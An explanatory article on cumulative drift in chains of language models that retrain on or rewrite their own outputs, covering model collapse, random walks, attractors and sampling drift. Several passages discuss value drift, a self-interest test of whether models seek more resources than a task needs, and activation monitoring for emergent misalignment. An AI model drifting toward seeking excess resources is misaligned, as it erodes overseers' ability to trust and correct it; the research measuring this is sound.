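# Cumulative drift when language models retrain on or rewrite their own outputs

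## How chains of models are built and what is measured along them

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier language models wrote, and they often rewrite or extend text that a model has already written or edited. When this step repeats, each output becomes the input to the next round, and changes too small to notice in one round may build up over many. This buildup is called cumulative drift. It is of practical interest because a long enough loop can degrade a model's output. It also raises a concern about values, because an AI system that helps to train its successors might come to favour different things over time without anyone having decided that it should.

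Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave an ordinary chat model a tendency, such as a superstitious optimism they label "lucky", by training it on a small set of answers in that style. They then asked this model open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and trained the next model on its answers. They repeated this with each new model, for twenty rounds in some runs, and measured after each round how strongly the tendency still showed.

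A chain is a sequence in which each member is produced from the output of the one before, and each round is called a generation. When the members are models trained wholly or partly on text from their predecessors, the process is called recursive training.

A chain can also run with no training at all. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human-written text and an instruction, such as to rephrase it without changing the meaning. They passed the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for fifty generations:

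text(i+1) = LLM(task, text(i))

In a transmission chain, a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. The design goes back to Frederic Bartlett's 1932 work on human memory. The model stays the same throughout and only the text changes, so a chain is good evidence of how the model tends to rewrite text, but it can't show that the model itself has changed.

### Training and sampling

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So for any question, the model defines a probability distribution over outputs, which gives the chance of each possible answer, and drawing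 an answer from that distribution is called sampling.

Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of advising a certain unhappy employee to resign. About 30 of 100 sampled answers will recommend resigning, but rarely exactly 30, and a model trained on those answers has no access to the original probability. Sampling also depends on settings, the best known of which is temperature. A value below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. This hardly matters in a single conversation, but in a chain a low temperature prunes rare outputs from the text that becomes the next training set, as Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

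Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities. Pretraining does this on a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller, more specific set. Supervised fine-tuning uses questions paired with example answers and raises the probability of those answers. Preference training uses a chosen and a rejected answer for each question and shifts the model towards the chosen one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. An older method first trains a separate reward model on human judgments, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point.

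The difference between supervised fine-tuning and preference training matters more in a chain than in a single round. Supervised fine-tuning trains each model to imitate its predecessor, so perfect imitation would produce no change. Preference training pushes the model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones. If the chosen answers always come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as in one of the designs that Roe and colleagues tried, the push is in the same direction in every generation.

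### Choices that shape a loop

Anyone building a recursive loop must first decide where each new model starts. In restarted training, every generation starts from the same base model, so only the data carry changes forward. Roe and colleagues ran their supervised chains this way, so any change in a model that didn't affect its answers was lost at the next restart. In continual training, each generation starts from the previous model's weights, so changes in the weights carry forward too. When Roe and colleagues used preference training, traits grew reliably in continual chains but mostly did not grow in chains that restarted from the initial model.

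What happens to the old data is a separate decision. Xie and Hu describe the training mixture at round t as

D(t) = (1 − λ) D(0) + λ p(t)

Here D(0) is the distribution of human data, p(t) is the distribution of the current model's output, and λ is the synthetic share, which may vary from round to round. Model output replaces the human data completely when λ is 1, while four fifths of every training set is still the original human data when λ is 0.2. A third policy is to accumulate data by keeping everything and adding each generation's output. If all the batches are of equal size, the human share falls to a half after one round and a tenth after nine, but never reaches zero. In the theory summarized by *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), full replacement inevitably leads to a loss of variety (one aspect of model collapse), while accumulation can keep the chain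 stable.

Diluting synthetic text may slow drift without changing the outcome. In the simplified model of a text corpus in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), the fraction of text replaced in each round controls how fast the corpus drifts but does not affect where it ends up. That corpus gradually loses its old text, whereas Xie and Hu's formula includes a supply of original human text that returns in every round.

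Loops also differ in which outputs they pass on. A loop can use everything the model writes, or only what is selected by a filter, a judge or a vote by users. Selection can raise quality, but it can also introduce bias. In a research agenda on AI systems that improve other AI systems, Quintin Pope describes a hypothetical case in which every step is ordinary data curation. A model cleans its own training data by deleting passages it finds factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it will delete favourable passages about them a little too often. The next model then learns from data that is more hostile to the group, and cleans its own data accordingly.

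A loop can combine these choices freely. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), the pipeline generates a large bank of candidate questions in each round, keeps a small selection, and uses a strong verified labeller to answer them. The next model then trains on all the verified data so far, starting from the same base model as every other generation. This loop is restarted, accumulating and selective, and a finding about it may not hold for a loop that differs in any one of those respects.

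### Where such loops occur

Some of these chains are deliberate. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a constitution that describes the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses this document to write synthetic conversations and responses and to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future versions of Claude on all of these. The material in this loop is directly about values, and the written constitution serves as a fixed reference. More generally, Kaplan (2026) observes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that training pipelines increasingly use a model's filtered outputs to update its weights.

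Other loops form without anyone designing them. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors in detecting machine-written text. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was lowest on the most heavily linked sites, at 11.6%, and highest on the least linked, at 27.5%. How much of this text reaches a new model depends on how its developer filters and weights web text, so the 24% figure does not measure λ. It does show that a developer who trains on the recent web is taking part in a chain, intentionally or not.

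Software agents form a transmission chain when they pass text to one another. For example, one agent summarizes a document, a second drafts a plan from the summary, and a third revises the plan. The instruction changes at every step, whereas the telephone-game experiments repeat the same rewrite fifty times, but later agents still receive only what earlier ones passed on.

### How a trait becomes a number

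A trait is a measurable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a bias or a readiness to refuse. The most direct way to score a trait is to count answers. Kaplan tested for self-interest with thirty questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would decline options that give it more resources or access than its task needs. A second language model sorted the replies, and the score was the percentage that declined.

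Counting misses replies that are still acceptable but a little more self-serving than before, so researchers also have a judge model give graded ratings. Roe and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate each answer from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and separately for coherence. The coherence rating helps identify misleading trait scores, such as when a model that has decayed into strings of lucky emojis scores very high for luckiness.

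It is also possible to bypass the answers and look inside the network. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. To find the direction that corresponds to harmlessness, say, they gave the starting model five standing instructions that embody the trait and five that contradict it, each paired with the same thirty questions. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction d. For each later version k of the model they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations to get h(k), and computed

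s(k) = h(k) · d, with drift s(k) − s(0)

So the reading is the model's position along a line fixed in advance, and drift is displacement from where it started.

These instruments can give very different results. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's self-interest score was 1.2 points below that of a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. The internal readings had moved steadily as the harmful share rose. This was one small model under deliberately bad training, so the exact numbers are not a guide to other systems. Still, the result makes unchanged answers weaker evidence that a model has not drifted.

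A value here is a trait that ranks outcomes or actions as better or worse. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure values with questions that call for a judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. They assembled 550 questions on eleven topics, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities gives a model's profile on each topic.

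Perez and colleagues instead measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length along their transmission chains. They measured positivity with a sentiment scorer that runs from −1 to 1. If a grim story grows more cheerful over fifty rewrites, the model tends to make prose more cheerful, but this doesn't show which outcomes it would favour if it had to choose. A cheerful paragraph can recommend a terrible decision. Text properties are useful because they are easy to measure and show clearly how repeated steps combine, but a result about positivity can at best suggest what a result about values might look like. Stance scores come closer to measuring values, but what a model endorses in a chat may differ from what it does as an agent.

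### One step and the whole distance

If x(t) is a model's score after generation t, the step change is x(t) − x(t−1) and the distance from the start is x(t) − x(0). The distance is the sum of the signed steps. On a 100-point scale with steps of 2 points each, twenty steps in the same direction put the chain 40 points from its start, while twenty steps that alternate up and down return it to its start. Measuring only the size of each step would not distinguish these two cases.

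If each step in a chain moves at most ε, the distance from the starting point after n steps is at most nε. With ε at 2 points on a 100-point scale, this bound reaches 100 points after fifty generations, so it no longer rules out any amount of drift.

Measurement noise can hide slow drift. When Kaplan put the same questions twice to the same unchanged model, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The smallest real shift the test could reliably detect was between about 3 and 11 points, depending on the model and its settings, and halving that figure takes four times as many questions. Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor would therefore miss a drift of one point per generation, which adds up to 20 points after twenty generations. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well would catch it. Roe and colleagues measured every generation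 against the seeded model and counted a trait as amplified only if it was at least 15 points higher in some generation from the fourth on. A control for randomness also helps. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran some prompts as exact repeats and others with the previous answer fed back in, so that the variation between repeats could serve as a baseline for the variation along a chain.

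Even a precise measurement of a chain's first step can be a poor guide to later steps. When Perez and colleagues asked models to write a new text inspired by the one they received, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one generation, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic by the ninth. A single-step test, which is how most evaluations work, would therefore have favored the model that was more toxic later in the chain.

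Pope raised the same difficulty about values, worrying that many updates, each appropriate where it occurs, can compound into a problem in a model's overall behaviour. This depends on whether successive updates cancel or add up, and whether they shrink as the chain goes on.

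## Random walks, directed drift and attractors

One equation covers the main ways in which many small changes can combine. If x(t) is again the score after generation t, then

x(t+1) = l + s(x(t) − l) + b + noise

Here l is a reference level, and s is the share of the distance from l that remains after one generation. The push b is the same in every generation, while the noise is drawn at random each generation and averages zero.

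If s is 1, l cancels out, which leaves x(t+1) = x(t) + b + noise. If b, the push, is zero, this is a random walk, in which each generation starts where the last one ended and nothing brings the chain back. If b is not zero, it is directed drift. If s is between −1 and 1, the process is attraction, in which the chain loses part of its distance from l at every step.

Suppose each generation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the chain runs for 50 generations. In a random walk most of the steps cancel. The variances of the 50 independent steps add up to 50, so the chain typically ends about 7 units from its start (√50 ≈ 7.1). A push of 0.3 per generation is small next to the noise, but it adds 15 units in 50 generations. The push's contribution grows in proportion to time, while the random spread grows only with the square root of time, so the push overtakes the spread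 after about 11 generations.

With s = 0.9, a chain keeps 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its initial distance from l after 50 generations. Each generation multiplies the existing variance by 0.81 and adds 1 through random noise. The variance stops changing when V = 0.81V + 1, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the continuous-time version, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, whose spread stabilises because a pull towards the origin offsets the noise.

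A pull also limits how far a push can move the chain. The chain settles, on average, at l + b/(1 − s). With s = 0.9, the push of 0.3 shifts that point by 3 units. Without the pull, the same push would move the chain 300 units in a thousand generations.

### What sets the pull, the push and the noise

Fresh human data is one possible source of pull in recursive training. Suppose the trait is the share of answers that give some piece of advice, a fraction λ of each training set is synthetic, and each model imitates its training set perfectly. The next score is then (1 − λ) times the share in the human data plus λ times the current score. This is the same equation with s = λ and l equal to the share in the human data. A training set with 10% human data therefore gives s = 0.9, and one with no human data gives s = 1, a random walk.

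Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat recursive training as a random walk of a model's parameters. Larger training sets make the random steps smaller, and any bias in how the model learns from its sample gives the steps a direction.

One of their simulations shows how much the direction of the errors matters. Each generation estimated the average of a normal distribution from data generated by the previous estimate. The unbiased method averaged 100 data points, while the biased one averaged 200 and added a constant of about 0.07. Both have a typical one-step error of 0.1 in each dimension, so they would score equally on a test of a single generation. But after 100 generations, these settings put the unbiased estimate about 1 unit from the truth in each dimension and the biased one about 7.

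### Telling the patterns apart

Under the equation, if two chains start with different scores, each generation multiplies the expected gap between them by s. The push doesn't change this gap because it affects both chains equally. Any gap between chains that start with the same score comes from noise alone. An experimenter should therefore start chains at widely separated points, run each start several times with new random seeds, and track both the gap between starts and the spread within each start.

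This table gives the expected results after 50 generations, with noise of 1 and two starting points 10 units apart:

| Settings | Average movement | Spread among repeats | Remaining gap between starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, b = 0 | none | 7.1 | 10 |
| s = 1, b = 0.3 | 15 units | 7.1 | 10 |
| s = 0.9, b = 0 | almost all the way to l | 2.3 | 0.05 |
| s = 0.99, b = 0 | about 40% of the way to l | 5.6 | 6 |

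Repeated runs matter because chains that start from the same text can end up far apart. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran 30-step loops in which a small OpenAI model kept extending its own text. Two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters of texts about 35% of the time. With only one run per prompt, researchers could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the prompt.

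Repeating the chain also makes a push detectable much sooner. In a single chain, a push of 0.3 per generation takes about 45 generations to add up to more than twice the random spread. Averaged over 20 chains, the push adds up to 1.5 units after only five generations, with a random error of about 0.5. The telephone-game experiments of Perez and colleagues suit this approach because they use 20 starting texts with five runs from each. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but pooling the estimates from all 20 texts gives a much more precise one, provided the noise is similar for each text.

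The chains also have to be long enough. After five generations, the spread is 2.2 for a random walk and 1.9 for a chain with s = 0.9, a difference few experiments could detect. After 20 generations, the spreads are 4.5 and 2.3.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, looked for a pull within a single series of scores instead of comparing separate starts. They studied conversations in which a model had to keep to fixed writing rules while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with them. At each turn they measured how far the model's word probabilities differed from those of a stronger reference model. They then fitted a line to the change in this difference from one turn to the next, as a function of its current level. The slope of that line is s − 1 in the notation used here. They interpret a negative slope as evidence of a restoring force that pulls the conversation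 back to an equilibrium.

Their slopes without reminders of the rules were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 for the three models. A slope of −1 means that s is zero, so the current score doesn't help predict the next one. Independent random numbers around a fixed average would give the same slope, because a lower number usually follows an unusually high one. Even a true random walk tends to produce a negative slope in a series as short as these eight-turn conversations, because the line is fitted around the series' own average. With reminders, one model had a slope of −2.44, which gives s = −1.44. A chain that followed this equation would swing more and more widely. The measurements show that scores stayed within a limited range over eight turns, but they are weak evidence that something pulled the scores back after a disturbance.

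Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) come closer to testing chains with different starting points in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They ran ten generations of restarted training on the models' own output and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. This consistency peaked in generation 3 for both sets of chains. By generation 10, it had fallen from 0.47 to 0.31 in chains that began with ordinary text, and from 0.54 to 0.33 in chains that began with artificially regular text. The gap between them shrank from 0.07 in generation 3 to 0.02 in generation 10, as it would if both were moving toward the same attractor.

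The rise before the fall doesn't fit the equation, though, because with s between 0 and 1 an average score moves steadily towards its resting point. Something else in the text must have been changing too, so a single score doesn't fully describe the state of these chains. The early trend in such a score can be the opposite of the later one.

### Where the simple tests mislead

Shrinking random steps can make the spread level off even when there is no pull. In an example from Xu and colleagues, each generation estimates an average from twice as many samples as the one before. The steps shrink so quickly that the total variance never exceeds twice that of the first estimate. Nothing pulls the chain towards the true average, so an early error persists. Comparing chains with different starting points would reveal the lack of a pull, because the gap between them would not close.

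A straight-line equation can mislead when there are several attractors, because it has only one resting point. Perez and colleagues found that positivity scores in chains of Llama 3 models ended up in two separate groups, whereas other models produced one. If texts with a positive score drift to 0.8 and texts with a negative score drift to −0.8, the equation's resting point could lie near 0, where hardly any chain ends. The experimenter therefore has to look at the individual endpoints and check whether repeats from one starting text all join the same group. If they do, the groups probably correspond to separate basins. If they split, chance helps to decide which group a chain joins.

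A split into two groups may also be temporary. If a chain has a 0.2% chance per generation of crossing between two regions, in either direction, only about a tenth of chains will have crossed after 50 generations, so the regions look like separate basins. After 1,000 generations, the region a chain started in has almost no bearing on which one it is in.

*On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) gives the general theory for repeated rewriting among paraphrases of the same content. If rewriting can eventually lead from any paraphrase to any other, the influence of the original text fades exponentially. The rate depends on the spectral gap, which corresponds to 1 − s. Bottlenecks between groups of paraphrases make this gap small, so the influence fades more slowly.

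A weak pull can also make a chain appear to have settled when it hasn't, even without any groups. With s = 0.99, a chain 5 units from its resting point moves back by only 0.05 units per generation on average, too little to see against noise of 1. A flat stretch therefore doesn't show that a chain has reached its resting point. A more informative test is to start new chains on the far side of the apparent plateau and see whether they approach it.

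Cycles look like endless change if each text is compared only with the one before. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen2.5-7B was repeatedly asked to rephrase "We begin with a prologue", and it kept alternating between "begin" and "start". The distance between neighbouring texts never shrinks, but every text matches the one two steps earlier. To detect such cycles, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared each paraphrase with the one two steps back. An average over many chains can also hide a cycle, because about half the chains may be in each phase at any moment.

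In the prologue example, the model always chose the most likely next token, so the same input always gave the same output. A single exact repeat therefore proves that the chain will cycle forever. When the model samples its tokens, a repeat is much weaker evidence of a cycle, because the next rewrite may differ. The absence of repeats is also weak evidence against a cycle, since the chain may enter one after the experiment ends.

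### Walks that stop

A random walk can also stop permanently. In the earlier example, a model has a 0.3 probability of advising an unhappy employee to resign. Suppose each new model trains on 100 answers from its predecessor and reproduces their proportions exactly. The share of "resign" answers then follows a random walk with no push in either direction, but it can't go below 0 or above 1, and the noise vanishes at both limits. If all 100 answers are "stay", neither the next model nor any later one will ever answer "resign". Population geneticists call this fixation.

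*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* proves for simple word-sequence models that a form's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next while its variance grows. In the employee example, the average probability of advising resignation over many chains must therefore remain 0.3, and every chain eventually reaches 0 or 1. So about 30% of chains end with a model that always advises resigning, and the rest end with one that never does.

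Every one of these chains converges, with steps that shrink to zero and a final state that is perfectly stable. Yet chains with the same start end at opposite extremes, and chance alone determines which. A process can therefore be a random walk and still converge. If a long series of models has settled on some value, that stability alone doesn't show that the training process favoured it, because a second series from the same starting model might have settled on the opposite.

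The choice of scale can make these patterns even harder to tell apart. Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 chains, starting from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, in which each generation estimated the variance from 100 samples of the previous one. The share of chains with a variance below 0.05 rose from about 10% after 100 generations to over 70% after 500, while the highest variance in any chain passed 10,000. The average squared error grew enormously even though most chains lost nearly all their variance.

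This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original. The typical chain therefore shrinks, in this case by about 1% per generation. The logarithm of the variance drifts steadily downward, even though the variance itself has no drift in either direction. Predicting what will happen to a single series of models requires looking at the typical chain as well as the average.

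### Where the idea of an attractor comes from

The word "attractor" came into this research from two sources, one of which is anthropology. A folktale can stay recognizable for centuries although hardly anyone retells it word for word. In his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*, Dan Sperber proposed that people change what they hear in similar ways, so that different versions gather around a few forms. The changes themselves then keep the tale stable, without faithful copying. Sperber called these forms attractors, but stressed that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". The term describes a statistical pattern whose causes still have to be found, for instance in human memory or in the local environment.

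*What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) found that researchers had used "attractor" in four ways. It could mean individuals' tendency to change things in a patterned way, a point around which versions cluster, a version that becomes more common, or an equilibrium at which the whole population settles. These often coincide in simple cases, which may be why the ambiguity went unnoticed.

Buskell separates them using an earlier model of smoking by Nicolas Claidière and Sperber. Each new generation of smokers chooses people to learn from, then adjusts what it has learned towards either 5 or 25 cigarettes a day. If people choose whom to learn from at random, the population gathers around those two numbers. If they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke 10 a day, it gathers around 10, even though they still adjust towards 5 or 25. Similarly, in the equation at the start, the pull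 is towards l, but a constant push makes the chain settle somewhere else. So if a loop also selects which outputs to keep, we can't predict where it will end from the model's rewriting habits alone.

The other source is dynamical systems theory, which studies fixed rules applied repeatedly to their own output. There, an attractor is a state or set of states that the system approaches from every point in a surrounding basin. It may be a fixed point, a cycle or something more complicated. This concept describes the long-run behaviour of a precisely defined rule, whereas Sperber's claim concerns a population in which individual versions may keep changing forever. Buskell points out that the anthropological terms sound as if they came from dynamical systems theory but are qualitative.

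The equation with s = 0.9 lies between the two. Without noise, l is an attractor in the mathematical sense. With noise, each chain keeps moving, but the distribution of many chains settles around l, much like Sperber's clusters of folktales.

Experiments on language models borrow from both traditions, so papers can use the word "attractor" on the basis of different evidence. Perez and colleagues use it for the resting point of an equation fitted to many chains. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, uses it for the centre of a cluster in which a single run stays for a while, whether or not other starting texts lead there. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses "basins" for the regions where a model's conversations with itself end up, whereas in mathematics a basin consists of starting points. A cluster of endpoints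 is good evidence that a model's outputs tend to end in particular regions. Calling one of those regions an attractor in the stricter sense also requires showing that chains from many different starting points approach it.

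## Sampling error and the loss of rare outputs

A chain of models can change even when nothing favours one output over another, because each model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's outputs. This effect, called sampling drift, is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### A normal distribution fitted to its own samples

The standard example replaces the language model with a normal distribution, or bell curve, defined by its mean (its centre) and its variance (a measure of its spread). In each generation, an experimenter draws M numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next curve. The variance represents the variety in a model's output. When the variance is zero, the curve produces the same number every time.

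Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the change in the variance v as

v(t+1) = v(t) × C/(M − 1)

Here C is a new draw in each generation from a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is M − 1, so the multiplier averages 1, and the variance averaged over all possible chains never changes.

The variance of a typical chain still shrinks, because the logarithm of the factor that multiplies it each generation averages about −1/M. With M = 100, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 10 on average over 1,000 generations, so the median variance is roughly e^−10 of the original, or one part in 22,000.

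The chains also diverge by chance, and after 1,000 generations the logarithm of the variance has a standard deviation of about 4.5 across chains. Only about one chain in 80 has more variance than it started with. The average variance is unchanged, but half of it comes from the roughly four chains in a million whose variance has grown more than 22,000-fold. An experimenter who ran a few hundred chains would almost certainly miss all of these and conclude that the average had fallen.

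These rare chains also explain why the average error grew so large in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, who prove that the expected squared error of the variance after t generations is (1 + 2/M)^t − 1 if the original variance is 1. With M = 100, this is about 20,000 after 500 generations.

Each generation also shifts the centre of the curve by a random error with variance v(t)/M. These shifts shrink as the curve narrows, and the centre eventually stops moving. Suresh and colleagues plot 25 chains that start from the same curve. All of them lose their spread, but their centres settle in different places. For any large M, half of all chains end with their centre more than about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began.

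Larger samples delay the collapse, but the end result is no closer to the original. Suresh and colleagues prove an upper limit on how long the collapse takes. With 100 samples per generation, the standard deviation has at least a 95% chance of being below a tenth of its original value after about 2,100 generations. With a million samples per generation, the same guarantee holds after about 21 million generations.

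### Attitudes as competing variants

For a language model, it is more natural to count answers, as in the earlier example of advice to resign. If a share p of a model's answers express some attitude, and the next model learns from M of them, the number expressing it varies like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Population geneticists call this the Wright–Fisher process and use it for gene variants that are neither helpful nor harmful. *Words as alleles* proves that a chain of Bayesian learners who pass on the frequencies of linguistic forms is equivalent to this process.

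The process has four basic properties:

- The expected share in the next generation is p.
- The variance of the change in one generation is p(1 − p)/M.
- The chance that the attitude vanishes in one generation is (1 − p)^M.
- The chance that it eventually takes over completely is p.

The last property is why about 30% of the chains in the earlier example ended with a model that always advised resigning.

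With M = 100, these formulas and standard approximations for the waiting times give the following results:

| | Attitude in 10% of outputs | Attitude in 1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in one generation | 3 points | 1 point |
| Chance of vanishing in one generation | 0.003% | 37% |
| Chance of vanishing within ten generations | under 18% | about 84% |
| Average time until fixation | about 65 generations | about 11 generations |
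| Chance of eventual takeover | 10% | 1% |

The 1% attitude is fragile because it appears in only one training answer on average. An output's survival depends on how many times it appears, not on its percentage. Suresh and colleagues prove that an output that appears c times in the original data survives t generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/t). An attitude in 1% of 100,000 answers appears 1,000 times, so it has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations.

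Sampling error can remove an attitude that only comes up in unusual situations, even when the training set is large. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified language model that learns separate next-word probabilities for each context, or possible stretch of preceding text. Each context has its own Wright–Fisher process, in which M is the number of training examples with that context. If a model trains on a million answers and only 50 concern whether to report a colleague's misconduct, sampling drift in its attitude to that question depends on those 50.

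Seddik and colleagues also calculate how fast variety disappears, measured as the chance that two randomly drawn outputs differ. On average, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, so with M = 100 it halves after 69 generations. With more than two possible outputs, the chance that a given one eventually replaces all the others is still its original share.

Random drift usually preserves the majority view on any single question, but across many questions some reversals are almost inevitable. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a 90% majority view and a 10% minority view. If nothing favours either side and every question drifts until only one view remains, the minority view takes over on ten of them on average. If the questions also drift independently, the chance of no reversals is less than one in 30,000. In a real network, attitudes share the same weights and probably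 don't drift independently, which changes the chance of no reversals but not the average.

### What larger samples can and cannot fix

Since the loss comes from finite samples, a developer could try to prevent it by generating more data in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves how fast the samples have to grow in the bell-curve example. If generation t has k(t) degrees of freedom, roughly its sample size, the variance goes to zero exactly when the sum of 1/k(t) over all generations is infinite. The sum is infinite if the sample size stays constant or grows linearly, though with linear growth it increases extremely slowly. If the sample size grows as a higher power of t, such as t^1.1, the sum is finite and the variance does not go to zero.

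This boundary matters less in practice than in theory. Starting from 100 samples, a typical chain with linear growth loses about 7% of its variance in 1,000 generations. With growth proportional to t^1.1, it loses about 5% in that time and about 10% if it runs forever. By generation 1,000, linear growth requires about 1,000 times the original amount of data, and t^1.1 growth requires about 2,000 times.

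Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for a much wider class of models with a fixed number of parameters. They assume that large estimation errors become exponentially rare as the sample size grows, and that this holds equally well for any parameters the chain reaches. If the estimates are unbiased and the sample size grows slightly faster than linearly over the generations, starting with enough data can make the chance of ending far from the true parameters as small as desired.

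A biased estimate can require more data. If the bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, the number of samples at generation t has to grow faster than t². Some standard methods need fewer samples. The bias in the usual estimate of an exponential distribution's rate, for example, shrinks in proportion to one over the sample size, so this estimate needs no more data than an unbiased one. But if the bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows, no schedule of sample sizes prevents collapse.

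A chain can also move towards the truth by luck. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a later estimate is better than the first one, made from real data. For the mean of a one-dimensional bell curve with constant sample sizes, this chance is about 35% after one synthetic generation and about 6% after 100. Increasing the sample size from one generation to the next raises these odds, but never to 50%. So without selection or new information, a chain is more likely to worsen the original estimate than improve it.

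### General results and their assumptions

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that the collapse occurs for almost any type of output, not just when outputs follow a bell curve or come from a short list of possible answers. The argument starts with a numerical feature of the outputs that has a limited range, such as the share that mention money. Because sampling is unbiased, the expected value of this feature in the next generation equals its current value. Such a quantity is called a martingale, and by a standard theorem, a martingale with a limited range must converge to some value.

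This holds for every such feature, so the whole distribution must settle as well. Resampling keeps changing any distribution that still contains more than one output. The chain can therefore settle only once all its outputs are identical, and chance determines which output that is.

Borkar assumes a fixed sample size, no outside data and a model that fits its sample exactly. If each generation includes even a small share of data from the original source, the theorem no longer applies and the chain keeps its variety. The exact fit is an equally strong assumption, because such a model could repeat the sentences in its training set in new proportions but never write a new one. Borkar acknowledges that errors in these assumptions would affect both the long-run outcome and the path towards it.

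The first theorem in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* concerns n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting what followed those words in the training text. When n is 1, the model ignores context and the chain of retrained models is exactly a Wright–Fisher process. With longer contexts, a phrase can disappear even if all its words survive.

The same paper illustrates this with models that predict each word from the previous two, first trained on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 generations, each trained only on the output of the one before, the models kept 41–47% of the original vocabulary but only about 17–21% of the three-word sequences. When a model no longer has a record of a two-word context, it falls back on a shorter one, so the text stays fluent but becomes more generic.

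Drift can remove errors as well as valuable rare outputs. In a pilot experiment that added rare spelling variants to Austen's text, the share of standard spellings rose over the generations. Rare words from the original text disappeared at the same time, because sampling tends to lose rare words whether or not they are mistakes.

The theorem also covers the opposite case, where each generation has unlimited data and so no sampling error. In a language with two words, A and B, and a model that looks only at the previous word, a distribution of word pairs reproduces itself exactly when AB is as common as BA. Practically every long text meets this condition, because after a switch from A to B, the next switch can only be from B to A. A chain with unlimited data therefore stays almost exactly where it starts.

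In this example, the possible resting points form a triangle whose corners are a text of only A, a text of only B and a text that alternates between them. Larger vocabularies and longer contexts produce shapes with many more dimensions, but every corner is still a sequence that repeats forever. With ten words and one word of context, there are more than a million corners.

Unlike a chain with an attractor, a chain with so many resting points stays wherever a disturbance moves it, like the random walk with s = 1 in the previous section. Finite samples disturb the chain in every generation, moving it from one resting point to another until it has lost its variety. Unlimited data would preserve the first model's mix of attitudes, including any mistakes in it, but would not restore a mix that had already changed.

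### How neural networks differ

A neural network generalizes from similar examples rather than just reproducing the proportions in its training data, so it usually gives some probability even to outputs that are missing from the data. Statisticians call this smoothing. Because of it, a lost attitude can return, and fixation need not be permanent.

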